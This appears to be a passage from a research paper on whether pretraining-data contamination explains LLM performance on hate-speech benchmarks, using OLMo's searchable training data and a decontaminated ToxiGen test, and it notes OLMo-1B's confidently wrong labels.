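A prompted model has no source dataset to overfit, but its pretraining data may contain the test texts. Edman and colleagues distinguish text contamination, where the training data include the texts, from text-label contamination, where the data also include their labels. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), websites copy new benchmarks so quickly that developers find it hard to keep them out of later training data.

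Llama-3's pretraining data are not public, so Shubeli and colleagues repeated their experiments with OLMo, a family of models whose training data are searchable. They searched for each test text as a whole or for any 13 consecutive words from it. They found 55.6% of Davidson's test texts, 60.0% of HatEval's and 33.7% of HateXplain's in the pretraining data. Only 0.2% to 0.7% were in the later instruction-tuning data, mostly in exercises that included the label. OLMo-7B was not consistently more accurate on the texts found in its training data, but those texts differed from the rest in type and class balance, so this does not rule out memorisation.

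The team then tested on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about groups of people, after removing every text that matched the pretraining data. OLMo-7B had an AUC of 0.870 on the remaining 880 test texts, compared with a mean of 0.873 on the three older benchmarks. BERT with 2,000 human labels reached 0.800. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of OLMo-7B's advantage, although ToxiGen's statements may be easier to classify than social media posts.

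The smallest model, OLMo-1B, had an AUC of 0.357 on the same ToxiGen texts, worse than a random ranking. It still gave high-confidence labels to 61% of the adaptation texts, and BERT classifiers trained on those labels had an average AUC of 0.371. The confidence scores did not reveal this failure, but a small sample of human labels would have.
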